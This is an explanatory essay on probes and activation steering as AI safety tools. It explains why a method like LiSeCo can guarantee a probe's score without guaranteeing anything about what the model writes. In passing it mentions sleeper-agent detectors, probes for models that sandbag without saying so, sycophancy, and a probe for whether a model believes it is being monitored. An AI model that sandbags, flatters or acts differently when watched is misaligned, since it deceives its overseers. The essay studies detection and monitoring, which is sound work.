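# When a probe's constraint is met but the behavioral constraint is not

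## Probes, interventions and the two constraints

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a text from the numbers a language model computes while it processes that text. Researchers first used probes to study what language models represent, for instance whether a model's internal numbers distinguish nouns from verbs. Developers now also use them to flag requests or replies that look harmful. Running a probe takes very little extra computation, because the model computes those numbers anyway.

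Some safety methods also change the model's internal numbers as it runs, until the probe's score falls within set limits, and a few come with a proof that it will. The proof covers the internal numbers, but the safety claim is usually about what the model writes. Judging that claim requires working out how the two relate, which takes some knowledge of how these methods work.

### From tokens to text

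Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers, usually several thousand of them) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can come to reflect whether the passage is about a river or a loan. The second part, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its result to what was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write this as

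h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ stands for the vectors after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the sum of the first two terms. (The formula leaves out some rescaling.) Because of this running sum, something that an early layer writes can stay in the vector until the end, whether or not any later layer reads it.

After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred rounds.

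An activation, written h, is the vector at one layer for one token. In an intervention, the experimenter changes h while the model runs, then lets the remaining layers run as usual on the changed vector. The experimenter can add a vector to h (steering), remove some information from it (erasure) or replace part of it with part of an activation from another input (an interchange intervention).

### Training a probe

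To train a probe, researchers collect texts with labels, say 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. They run each text through the model, whose own weights stay fixed, and record h at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the prompt. Then they fit a classifier to the recorded activations and labels. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property typically has the form

f(h) = σ(w · h + b)

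Here w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Any cut-off on f corresponds to a flat boundary in activation space, perpendicular to w.

Many papers report a probe's quality as AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing yields 0.5, and perfect separation yields 1.0.

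A probe's labels determine what it predicts, and it is easy to train a probe on one thing and make claims about another. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two probes at the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. One was trained to predict whether the request was harmful, and the other whether a panel of judge models would rate the reply unsafe. For a request to depict domestic violence graphically, the first probe gave 0.998 and the second 0.069. The model refused, so both probes were right, but a developer who took the first score as a forecast of the model's behavior would have been wrong.

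### The two constraints

The judge of an output can be a person, another model or a fixed rule. Suppose the judge scores the finished reply for the unwanted property, such as toxicity. The downstream score g(h) is that score as a function of the activation h at the chosen layer. Computing it means running the remaining layers from h, letting the model write its reply, and having the judge score that reply. Everything else is held fixed, including the other tokens' activations and the random choices among likely tokens.

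With higher scores meaning more of the unwanted property, and with α and β as the highest tolerable values, the two requirements are:

- Probe constraint: f(h) ≤ α
- Behavioral constraint: g(h) ≤ β

The activations that satisfy the first line make up the allowed region. This region is easy to describe because f is a weighted sum passed through a squashing function. A few lines of algebra are enough to find how to move any h across its boundary. The function g is harder to analyze because it includes all the remaining layers, the generation of the text and the judge, so proofs tend to concern f. If the probe is trained on labels that describe the model's outputs, f approximates g on the examples the researchers collected, but that is little evidence that it does so on activations unlike those examples.

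### Monitoring and enforcement

A developer can use a probe constraint to monitor a model or to enforce a limit on it, and the two uses need different evidence.

In monitoring, the probe checks the activation and raises an alarm when f(h) exceeds α, without changing how the model runs. The important quantity is how often the model goes on to write something unsafe when the probe reads "safe". This can be measured on held-out data if they resemble the inputs the model will receive, whether or not the model itself uses the information that the probe reads. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 detector for sleeper agents, which are models with a harmful behavior that stays hidden until a trigger appears. The detector was used only to detect triggered inputs, and scores along a single direction in the activations picked them out with an AUROC above 0.99.

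Monitoring probes can also predict behavior well. Li and colleagues' reply-safety probe reads only the prompt, yet it reaches an AUROC of 0.983 on Llama against the judges' labels of the replies. It still reaches 0.973 among harmful requests alone, so it does more than recognize harmful requests. On three other model families, the AUROC over all requests ranges from 0.889 to 0.938.

An enforcement method edits the activation. In *LiSeCo*, for example, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) train a linear probe for each layer and choose a range of acceptable scores. During generation, their method leaves an activation alone if its score is already in that range. Otherwise it adds the smallest vector that brings the score into the range. This guarantees that the edited activation meets the probe's constraint, but Cheng and Amo Alonso call control of model behavior an open problem and say that guarantees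 about the output text require rigid assumptions.

To evaluate enforcement, we need to know what the model writes after the edit. The probe's held-out accuracy is not enough to predict this, because it was measured on activations that the model produced by itself, and the model might never have produced the edited activation.

A probe can be a perfect monitor and still fail when used for enforcement. Suppose a model stores the same toxicity signal in two places in h, as the numbers a and b, which are equal on every ordinary text. The probe has learned to read a, so f(h) = a, while the later layers read only b, so g(h) = b. On ordinary text, the output is safe whenever the probe reads "safe". If an enforcement method then sets a to zero and leaves b unchanged, the probe constraint provably holds, but the output is as toxic as before. No test on unedited activations could have revealed this,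 because a probe that had learned to read b would have had exactly the same scores.

### Decodable is weaker than used

A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from activations. The model makes causal use of the property if changing that information changes the output, which is a stronger condition. In the toy case, *a* is decodable but the model makes no causal use of it. Real probes may also decode information that the model doesn't use, and two older studies did much to make researchers take this possibility seriously.

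In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own ability to learn. They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, using part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 grammatical tags. For comparison, they built a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only get them right by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

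A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer, which can learn more complicated rules, did about as well on the real tags (97.3) but much better on the random ones (92.8). Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the real and the control score selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. Because the second probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones, its high score on the real tags is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

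*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to probes on step-by-step reasoning, where a probe might do well merely by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat that control.

High selectivity shows that the information is in the activations in an accessible form, but not whether the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied that question in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. They then trained probes to tell past from present, using separate sentences in both tenses. With one of their architectures,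 the probe reached 82.8 percent accuracy on the network that had seen only past tense and 82.9 percent on a network trained on equally many ordinary pairs, compared with 50 percent for chance.

Much of that information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, both figures dropped to about 63 percent, still above chance and almost equal. They also ran an artificial test in which the network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings, and a probe could detect it well above chance even though it was irrelevant to the task.

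These networks were small and older in design than transformers, so the percentages do not carry over to current models, but the basic observation does. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle both images and text. In each, a probe scored at least 0.999 at every layer. Intervening along a single direction produced the selective effect the experimenters were looking for in Chameleon-7B, but neither a single direction nor a set of several did so in BAGEL. Probe accuracy could not have distinguished the two models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about causes. Testing those hypotheses requires an intervention, such as amnesic probing, which removes what the probe reads and measures the effect on behavior.

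### When the text gives the answer away

Before any intervention, a simpler check is to test whether a classifier without access to the model's internals performs as well as the probe. If word counts are enough to separate the examples, the probe may have learned to use them too.

The LessWrong post *probing is not enough a validity audit for any probe* (2026) describes a probe trained to detect whether a model believes it is being monitored. The probe reached an AUROC of 1.00. However, the condition was set by a single tag in the prompt marking the user as a free-tier customer, so a text search for the tag would also have sorted the prompts perfectly. Deleting the tag lowered the probe's AUROC to 0.50, which is chance, while deleting a random stretch of the same length lowered it only to 0.88. The probe had been detecting the tag, and its perfect score was no evidence that the model held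 any belief about monitoring. Steering along the probe's direction changed behavior no more than steering along a random direction, but the post treats this result as inconclusive because the behavior was so rare.

Published probes show the pattern in milder forms. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tests probes for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. On factual questions, a classifier based on word frequencies alone scored 0.97 for Google's Gemma, and it trailed the probe by only 0.01 to 0.03 across that model's test sets. For harmful requests, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that probes exceeded 98 percent accuracy and simple word-count classifiers mostly exceeded 95 percent. In one scenario that Li and colleagues tested, where the model had to adopt a persona, reply length alone scored 0.995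 on Llama, and Mistral was the only one of the four model families with a probe that beat length.

How much this matters depends on what the probe is used for. A monitor that reads surface cues can work well while the cues are present. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes without those cues, on models that deliberately underperform (sandbagging) and never mention it in their text. Sandbagging probes scored 0.89 in the ordinary evaluation but 0.51 on these models. Enforcement has a problem even when the cues are present, because if w mostly tracks the wording of the prompt, there is no particular reason to expect that moving an activation along w will change what the model writes next.

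Some probes detect more than a prompt's wording. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses XSTest, a set of prompts in which both safe and unsafe requests contain alarming words. The probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931 on it, while the best text classifier scored 0.728. On a second, independent set of prompts, the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model.

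The LessWrong audit also includes a refusal probe that passed its tests. The test prompts came in harmful and harmless versions with the same trigger words. The probe's direction separated the two versions with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.59 for text statistics. Removing that direction from the activations lowered the model's refusal rate from 0.79 to 0.47, while removing a random direction changed it by 0.02.

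## Writing down what is guaranteed and what is claimed

The drop in refusals shows that the model uses what that probe had found. An enforcement method must also keep some quantity within a limit, and we need to know which quantity that is to understand what the method guarantees. LiSeCo is the clearest case because its designers wrote out the optimization problem, proved the solution, and stated the extra condition under which the proof would apply to the text.

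*Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso, 2024) applied the method to toxicity alone. Its abstract described an edit "guaranteed (in probability) to steer the output into the allowed region", but the theorem behind that phrase is about activations. The revised paper, *LiSeCo*, is worded more carefully and adds sentiment and the choice between languages.

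### The smallest edit that satisfies the probe

LiSeCo adds a vector θ to the activation at each layer it controls. Ideally, it would choose all these vectors together:

minimize ‖θ_1‖² + ‖θ_2‖² + … + ‖θ_T‖²

subject to f_ℓ(h_ℓ + θ_ℓ) ≤ α at every layer ℓ

and h_(ℓ+1) = layer_(ℓ+1)(h_ℓ + θ_ℓ)

Here ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, and f_ℓ is the probe for layer ℓ. The first line keeps the edits short, on the assumption that text quality suffers less when the activations stay close to what they would have been. The second line is the probe constraint. In the third line, each layer's input is the previous layer's output, including any edits.

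Solving this exactly would mean working backward from the last layer and computing gradients through the model during generation. That is slow, and the layers are too irregular for the result to be a guaranteed optimum anyway. Cheng and colleagues therefore drop the third line and solve each layer separately:

minimize ‖θ‖² subject to f(h + θ) ≤ α

The edits may no longer be the smallest possible in total, but the constraint still holds at every edited layer because LiSeCo computes each edit from the activation that arrives there, which already includes the effects of earlier edits. The revised version also allows a lower bound on the score, so it can raise a score as well as lower it.

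The separate problem has a short solution. Since σ always increases, f(h + θ) ≤ α is the same requirement as

w · (h + θ) + b ≤ σ⁻¹(α), where σ⁻¹(α) = ln(α / (1 − α))

The left side is the probe's raw score, before σ squashes it into a probability. If the raw score of h is already low enough, θ is zero. Otherwise the edit has to lower the raw score by a known amount. Any θ splits into a part along w and a part perpendicular to w, and the perpendicular part adds length without changing the score. The shortest edit therefore lies entirely along w:

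θ* = [σ⁻¹(α) − (w · h + b)] / ‖w‖² × w

To see that the edited activation must land in the allowed region, substitute θ* into the raw score. The term w · h + b cancels, which leaves exactly σ⁻¹(α), and the probe's score is exactly α. (LiSeCo's probes have no constant b, which changes nothing. In the revised paper, the proof appendix prints the final formula without the inverse on σ, but the inverse belongs there.)

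The edit sets the activation's coordinate along w to a fixed value and changes nothing else. The designers wanted this because it disturbs the model as little as possible. The edit therefore also leaves unchanged any second copy of the information that lies perpendicular to w, as in the earlier toy case.

The proof uses no facts about the language model or how we obtained w. If we drew w at random or trained it on shuffled labels, the edited activation would still be guaranteed to land in the region. So the theorem cannot be evidence that the region matches the behavioral constraint.

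With α = 0.01, every edited activation gets a probe score of 0.01. This doesn't mean that at most one output in a hundred will be toxic, even if the probe's scores match the observed frequencies on unedited activations.

An appendix to the paper swaps the two goals. It limits the length of the edit and minimizes the probe's score within that limit. The solution again moves along w, but now the length of the edit is guaranteed and the probe's score is not. In general, an optimization method guarantees that its constraint is met, but doesn't guarantee any particular value for the quantity it minimizes.

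### When the guarantee would reach the output

In another appendix, Cheng and colleagues give a condition under which control of the activations becomes control of the text. They call it Lemma C.1. With g as the downstream score, the condition is

f(h) = g(h) for every h in ℝ^d

where d is the number of numbers in an activation. The proof takes one step. If the two functions agree everywhere, then the activations with f(h) ≤ α are the same ones as those with g(h) ≤ α, so keeping h in the first set keeps it in the second.

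Cheng and colleagues themselves think this assumption rarely holds. It covers "every h", including activations that no text would produce, and edited activations may be among them.

The shape of f is another obstacle. A linear probe's score doesn't change when h moves perpendicular to w, so for g to equal f, the judge's score of the finished text must not change either. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, 4,095 independent directions are perpendicular to w. They carry the topic, the grammar, the speaker's attitude and whatever else the model represents, and none of them could affect how toxic the reply is.

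The lemma also treats one layer at a time, with the later layers unedited. LiSeCo usually edits many layers and repeats the edits for each new token. In practice, the probe would therefore have to equal a function that includes these further edits.

The argument can work with a condition weaker than equality everywhere. Any such condition must still involve g, which the closed-form edit does not take into account.

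The 2024 version relied on a looser assumption, that the region marked off by a linear probe captures the meaning of the text being generated. Cheng and colleagues checked this by measuring how well the probes classified held-out comments. Average accuracy across layers was between 86.0 and 89.6 percent for the three base models. Because the assumption concerns text the model has yet to generate, these results are good evidence only that toxicity can be decoded from text the model has already processed.

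### An example with two numbers

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the probe uses only the first, so w = (1, 0) and b = 0. For the activation h = (3, 3), the raw score is 3 and the probe gives a probability of about 0.95. The developer wants 0.01.

Since ln(0.01/0.99) is about −4.6, the first number has to move from 3 to −4.6. The edit has length 7.6, and the edited activation is (−4.6, 3). The probe constraint now holds exactly.

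Now suppose the rest of the model, together with the judge, is just as simple. It computes its own raw score u · h and applies σ to get the probability of a bad output. The table shows what the same edit does for four choices of u, each of length 1.

| u | Component of u along w | Raw output score, before → after | Probability of a bad output, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.436) | 0.9 | 4.0 → −2.8 | 0.98 → 0.06 |
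| (0.1, 0.995) | 0.1 | 3.3 → 2.5 | 0.96 → 0.93 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 3.0 → 3.0 | 0.95 → 0.95 |
| (−0.1, 0.995) | −0.1 | 2.7 → 3.4 | 0.94 → 0.97 |

The probe's score falls from 0.95 to 0.01 in every row. In the first row the edit nearly works, although 0.06 is still six times the value the developer asked for. In the second row it has almost no effect on the output, and in the last it makes the output worse.

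The numbers follow from a simple rule. Because the output's raw score is u · h, adding θ changes it by u · θ. The edit points along w, so

change in raw output score = (length of the edit) × (component of u along w)

with a minus sign here because the edit moves against w. In the second row that is 7.6 × 0.1, a drop of 0.76. In the first it is 7.6 × 0.9, a drop of 6.8. (If w is not of length 1, divide it by its length before taking the component.)

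Tightening α does little to fix the second row. Each tenfold reduction in α requires the probe's raw score to fall by about another 2.3, but the output's raw score falls by only a tenth of that. Bringing the probability of a bad output down to 0.01 would take an edit of length about 79, which would put the probe's own probability around 10⁻³³. The model has almost certainly never produced an activation like that, so in a real network we couldn't predict what the later layers would do with it.

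In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a component of about 1/64 along each other, well below even the 0.1 in the example. A trained probe should do better than a random direction, but without evidence we should still expect the component to be close to zero.

Real models are not linear, so u is not one fixed direction. Write s for the raw output score and ∇s for its gradient, the direction in which s rises fastest at a given point. The exact version of the rule is then

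s(h + θ) − s(h) = ∫₀¹ ∇s(h + tθ) · θ dt

The edit's effect equals its length times the gradient's component in the edit's direction, averaged over the path from h to h + θ. The gradient at h reasonably approximates this average only for short edits. We can't determine the gradient or its average from the probe's accuracy.

### What LiSeCo's tests measured

The 2024 experiments used Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Cheng and colleagues trained the probes on 30,000 online comments that people had labeled as toxic or not, then had the models continue prompts from a standard toxicity dataset. They evaluated the continuations with a separate classifier trained on Twitter data.

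The probe scores stayed below the chosen limit, as the algebra requires. The judge also counted fewer continuations as toxic at lower limits, and at a limit of 0.01 Llama did about as well as its instruction-tuned version. But the share of toxic continuations was within the limit only for Mistral, and was higher than the limit for Llama and Pythia.

Cheng and colleagues suspected that the probes and the judge measured toxicity differently, so they checked how similarly the two ranked the texts. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlation was 0.38 for Mistral, 0.20 for Llama and a statistically insignificant 0.06 for Pythia. The limit held only for Mistral, which fits their explanation, though even Mistral's correlation is far from the equality in the lemma.

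Some of Mistral's apparent success, though, may have come from meaningless text. At the 0.01 limit, the paper's example continuation for Mistral is a string of broken words followed by quotation marks, which a toxicity judge would presumably rate as non-toxic. This is one example, and human raters found LiSeCo's text fairly natural overall, but their ratings fell as the limit got stricter, most visibly for Mistral.

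These tests were also too small to check a limit of 1 percent. Without the edit, 25 continuations would have been toxic for Llama, and 37 each for Mistral and Pythia. If none of 25 texts is toxic after the edit, the true rate could still be as high as 11 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Supporting a claim of 1 percent takes about 300 texts with no failures.

The revised paper uses larger tests, with 500 prompts for sentiment, 160 to 186 for toxicity, and 200 for language. The probe scores again fell within the chosen range in every setting. Cheng and colleagues also compared the judge's scores for the output with the setting. The two would match under the lemma's condition. They didn't match, but they moved together, so a lower limit gave less negative, less toxic or less English text. Control was nearly complete from English to Spanish but incomplete for toxicity and sentiment.

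Sentiment scores shifted gradually as the limit changed. Toxicity and language scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, and a lower limit changed how many fell at each end. So a developer who sets a middling limit for toxicity will probably get a mixture of clean and fully toxic replies, rather than mildly toxic ones.

For toxicity and sentiment, the same classifier labeled the probes' training data and judged the outputs. (For language, the correct labels were known.) Sharing the classifier is a sensible way to bring f closer to g, because both then rely on the same standard for toxicity. But it also hides the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier misses some kind of insult, the probe learns to miss it too, and the final score doesn't reflect the error. Because a mismatch remained even with a shared classifier, disagreement over what counts as toxic can't fully explain the gap seen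 in 2024.

One likely contributor is that the labels describe finished text. In the 2024 setup, the probe is trained to classify a finished comment as toxic or not from its last token. During generation, the same probe is applied to unfinished text, where what matters is whether the continuation will be toxic. A reply can be harmless until its first toxic word. If the probe's score is still below the limit just before that word, LiSeCo makes no edit because the probe constraint is already met.

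Because of this restraint, replies that were already acceptable mostly stay as they were, whereas methods that always intervene sometimes make them less natural. Cheng and colleagues still recommend using LiSeCo preemptively, because it is unclear when it can bring a text back from an undesirable state. Once a text has reached that state, its earlier words are part of the context, and the attention layers keep processing them.

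### The same proof with different results

The most informative numbers in the revised paper come from a test of which layers to edit. The test steers three models from English to Spanish and measures the average probability a language classifier assigns to the continuation being in Spanish.

| Layers edited | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.437 | 0.456 | 0.467 |
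| Middle only | 0.783 | 0.456 | 0.574 |
| Last only | 0.400 | 0.446 | 0.416 |
| All before layer 8 | 0.803 | 0.456 | 0.763 |
| Layer 8 and later | 0.987 | 0.919 | 0.988 |
| All | 0.987 | 0.964 | 0.975 |

In every row, the same theorem guarantees that wherever LiSeCo edits, the activation lands in the region that the probe labels Spanish. But the outputs range from 0.400 to 0.988.

The last layer gave the lowest figure in the table for all three models. This is the most surprising result, because hardly any computation remains after that layer and one might expect f and g to be closest there. It is possibly because the probe's direction separates English from Spanish in the text so far, which is not necessarily the direction that makes Spanish words more likely to come next.

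Editing every layer gave high scores but made the text less fluent. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, was 41.8 for Mistral with all layers edited and 11.8 with only layers 8 and later edited. For Llama, the two figures were 21.5 and 11.0. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend editing roughly the last two-thirds of the layers. They found that setting by looking at outputs, because the probe scores would have been in range whichever layers they chose.

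They also tried 100 prompts each of poems, European Parliament proceedings and computer code, all unlike the probes' training data. Gemma did worst on code, scoring 0.287, compared with 0.913 on prompts that resembled the training data. With 100 prompts, chance might move such a score by about 0.09 in either direction, far too little to explain the drop.

One of the printed examples suggests how this can happen. Given a line of code that defines a list, Gemma under LiSeCo continues with a comment in Portuguese. The probe had learned to tell English from Spanish, and Portuguese may well fall on the Spanish side of its boundary. If so, the activation was in the allowed region and the model did stop writing English, but the region the developer called "Spanish" also included Portuguese.

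Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) extended the language application in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*. They present some of the first quantitative evidence that activation steering alone can control the language of a text while keeping it coherent. They also write that even when a linear probe accurately separates the activations of two languages, moving an activation into one language's region may not make the model write in that language.

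Michaelov and colleagues still see an advantage in the guarantee. LiSeCo works with any linear classifier, so they expect better classifiers to help show which representations actually shape the output language. This seems right to me only in a limited sense, as a way to interpret failures. When the edit certainly reached the region and the text is still in the wrong language, the edit's arithmetic is not at fault, and the researcher can look for a better region or layer. The proof is therefore useful for diagnosis, even where it doesn't support a safety claim.

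### A success rate that the probe awards itself

LiSeCo's papers report both probe and behavioral results, so a reader can compare them. Other work reports a probe measurement under a name that suggests behavior. For example, *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train linear probes whose directions are accurate, stable and take little compute to find. It then uses those directions for steering and reports the results as "steering controllability".

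The edit is the same kind as LiSeCo's. At each layer, a formula gives the smallest step along w that brings the probe's probability to a target of 0.9999 when steering toward a concept or 0.0001 when steering away from it. The main measure, the probe-target success rate, is the fraction of layer–prompt pairs in which the probe's probability ends up at or beyond its target. Gao and colleagues tested four datasets (factual statements, hate speech, sarcasm and sentiment) in both directions, and the success rate was 1.000 in all eight settings.

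This result was almost guaranteed, because the formula sets the step so that the probe reaches the target, and the measure then checks whether it did. A lower number would have meant a programming error or a rounding problem. Two other figures in the same table are more informative. Between 54 and 83 percent of the pairs needed an edit, and the edits had medians between 3.6 and 12.4 and a maximum of 249. The two-number example gives most reason to worry about what the later layers will do when edits are that large.

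The appendix gives one example per setting. In the example for steering toward hate, the model wrote, "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society." One example can't establish a failure rate, but it shows that the model can write a benign sentence in a setting where the success rate on the probe is perfect.

Gao and colleagues note that success on the probe's score does not guarantee the quality of the text, and they tested the outputs separately. They ran 100 neutral prompts about movies with three random seeds each, and a language model judged the results without knowing which method had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the strength of the target sentiment averaged 1.74 without steering and 2.88 with RAPTOR, a real but modest effect. These averages cover only the 160 of 300 cases in which every version of the text was valid.

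The comparison method in that test, Gaussian Concept Subspace, reached 2.14. Gao and colleagues set its edit strength by the same rule, so it should also have moved its own probe's score to the target. If both methods always reach their probe targets, their success rate on those targets can't explain why one moves the text more than the other. By the rule from the example, the difference has to come from the length of the edits or from how well each direction lines up with whatever the model uses. The result is at least as consistent with RAPTOR having found a better direction as with Gao and colleagues' interpretation, which is that better control of the probe's score translates into better control of sentiment.

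### A form for both constraints

It helps to fill in six items before judging a claim of this kind. The last column shows them filled in for LiSeCo's steering from English to Spanish.

| Item | What to write down | LiSeCo, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Every layer at which the method edits or checks activations | Layer 8 and later, in the recommended setting |
| Tokens | Which tokens' activations it edits, and which ones the probe was trained on | Edits: the current token at each step of generation |
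| Region | The probe, its training labels and the limits on its score | A linear English–Spanish probe, trained on text whose language was known, with a chosen range of scores |
| Output property | What must be true of the finished text, including whether it must make sense | The continuation is in Spanish; fluency measured separately |
| Judge | Who or what decides, and whether the same judge labeled the probe's data | A language classifier, which did not label the probe's data |
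| Inputs | Which prompts the outputs came from, and how many | 200 prompts like the training data; 100 each of poems, parliamentary proceedings and code |

The first three items belong to the probe constraint and the last three to the behavioral constraint. Each set should yield one complete sentence:

- Guaranteed: at layers ___, for tokens ___, the edited activation has a probe score within ___.
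- Claimed: on inputs ___, the judge ___ finds that the output has property ___ in ___ of ___ cases.

For LiSeCo, the first sentence is true of any input. The second needs a different number for each kind of input. For Gemma, the average score it relies on is 0.913 on familiar prompts and 0.287 on code. RAPTOR's success rate of 1.000 can fill in only the first sentence. The second has to use the result from the movie prompts, which was 2.88 out of 10.

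## Checking whether the guarantee can carry over to the output

The guaranteed sentence would imply the claimed one if every activation with an acceptable probe score led to an acceptable output. LiSeCo's lemma ensures this by requiring f and g to be equal everywhere, which is a much stronger condition than necessary.

### A one-sided condition with a margin

Let R be the set of activations that can actually occur while the method is running. It contains the edited activations and also those the method leaves alone because their scores are already acceptable. Suppose that

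g(h) ≤ f(h) for every h in R

If the method enforces f(h) ≤ β, then g(h) ≤ f(h) ≤ β, and the output meets the behavioral constraint. The probe can overestimate the harm by any amount, which only causes some unnecessary edits. The values of f and g outside R don't matter.

A trained probe will sometimes understate the harm, so we should allow for an error e:

g(h) ≤ f(h) + e for every h in R

Now the method has to enforce f(h) ≤ β − e, which gives g(h) ≤ (β − e) + e = β. A developer who tolerates a score of 0.05 and knows that e is 0.03 would set the probe's limit at 0.02. If e is 0.05 or more, no usable limit is left, because a probability can't go below zero. (Raw scores have no lower bound, so a margin on raw scores avoids this problem.)

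The hard part is finding e, because it must hold for edited activations. A developer could run held-out texts through the model, compare the probe's score with the judge's, and take the largest shortfall, but this only measures the error on unedited activations. In the earlier toy case with two copies of the toxicity signal, this estimate of e is exactly zero no matter how many texts the developer tries, yet after the edit the error is as large as the copy the edit left in place.

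We should generally expect editing to increase the error, because it usually lowers f more than g. In the first row of the two-number example, the raw output score exceeds the raw probe score by 1.0 before the edit and by 1.8 after it.

The margin also depends on the limit. Suppose the developer in that example measures the gap of 1.8 and tightens the raw probe limit by the same amount, from −4.6 to −6.4. This makes the edit longer and widens the gap to 1.9, so the probability of a bad output is 0.012, still above the intended 0.01. The developer has to repeat the calculation until the gap stops growing, which happens at a raw probe limit of about −6.6. With a real model, each repetition requires generating and judging new outputs.

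For a method like LiSeCo, every edited activation has a probe score of exactly α. On those activations, e is the judge's worst score minus α, so estimating it requires measuring outputs after the edit. A finite sample of outputs can't establish the worst case, so in practice the result is a failure rate with a confidence limit.

### Certificates for compressed representations

Control engineers have a similar problem with latent safety filters, which are controllers that check a learned, compressed representation of a robot's situation and override commands that would lead to danger. The guarantee has to hold for the physical robot, and *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) works out when it does.

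Let x be the physical state, E(x) its compressed representation, and S(x) its true safety, which is negative when the state is unsafe. A function φ of the representation is a certificate if

φ(E(x)) ≤ S(x) for every state x that the system can reach

The physical state is then safe whenever φ is zero or higher. This is the one-sided condition from above, with the inequality reversed because φ and S measure safety while f and g measure harm.

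Because φ depends only on E(x), it has the same value for all states that share a representation. That value can't exceed the safety of the least safe of them. If a safe and an unsafe state share a representation, no certificate can classify the safe one as safe.

One of the paper's examples is a cart that balances a pole on a track, with an encoder that keeps the pole's motion and discards the cart's position. Two runs start with the same tilt, but the first cart is at rest in the middle of the track and the second is 1.5 meters off center and rolling outward. The representations and the controller's commands are identical throughout, yet the first cart leaves the track after 9.0 seconds and the second leaves at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. A monitor that reads only the representation and the commands can't distinguish the two runs. Perfectly predicting how the representation will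 change doesn't help, because the cart's position doesn't affect the representation.

Mootz and colleagues also construct a system for which no certificate exists. The representation contains no information about the system's hidden variable, which grows without limit, and true safety falls without limit as that variable grows. If the fall in safety is bounded, a cautious certificate is still possible.

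For systems whose hidden part stays under control, there is a proven bound with two margins. One covers errors in predicting the representation, and the other, the fiber defect, covers how far true safety can drop among states that share a representation. Designers can include both margins in the certificate, much like replacing β with β − e, but they must then verify the filter's condition again at the new boundary.

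The two margins behaved very differently in a test on 30 pairs of small learned encoders. One encoder in each pair was trained with an extra objective, to keep the cart's position recoverable. These encoders had higher prediction error on average (1.29 against 0.96), but the objective reduced the median estimated fiber defect from 0.803 to 0.032. In the main setting, the bound left a usable safe range for 29 of the 30 encoders with the objective and for none of the 29 comparable encoders without it.

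The remaining encoder let the cart leave the track. On that run, the value of a certificate calibrated on the encoder's other runs was still 0.26, which indicates safety, when the cart reached the edge. The other 59 encoders all kept the cart on the track, so the test compares what could be proved about the encoders rather than how safely they behaved. Mootz and colleagues note that their margins are estimated from samples and do not certify any of the encoders.

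### Why one token's activation does not fix the output

Mootz and colleagues study carts, so applying their argument to language models is an inference, based on how transformers work.

A linear probe reduces an activation to one number, so different activations can get the same score. Even the full activation is only part of the model's state. In later layers, attention also brings in information from other tokens' activations, so the same activation can lead to different outputs in different contexts.

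For example, suppose two prompts end with "Continue the list", one after a list of baking ingredients and the other after a list of ingredients for a bomb. The final token's activations will probably differ somewhat, because earlier attention layers have mixed in some context. But if those layers haven't yet brought in what the list is for, a probe on the final token at that layer can't detect it, while later layers can still get it from the earlier tokens. Editing the final token's activation doesn't remove the information from those tokens.

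The definition of g held the other tokens' activations fixed, so there is really a separate function for each context c. The condition becomes

g_c(h) ≤ f(h) + e for every context c and activation h that can occur together

The margin e now has to cover the worst context in which an activation can occur. An attacker who writes the prompt controls much of that context.

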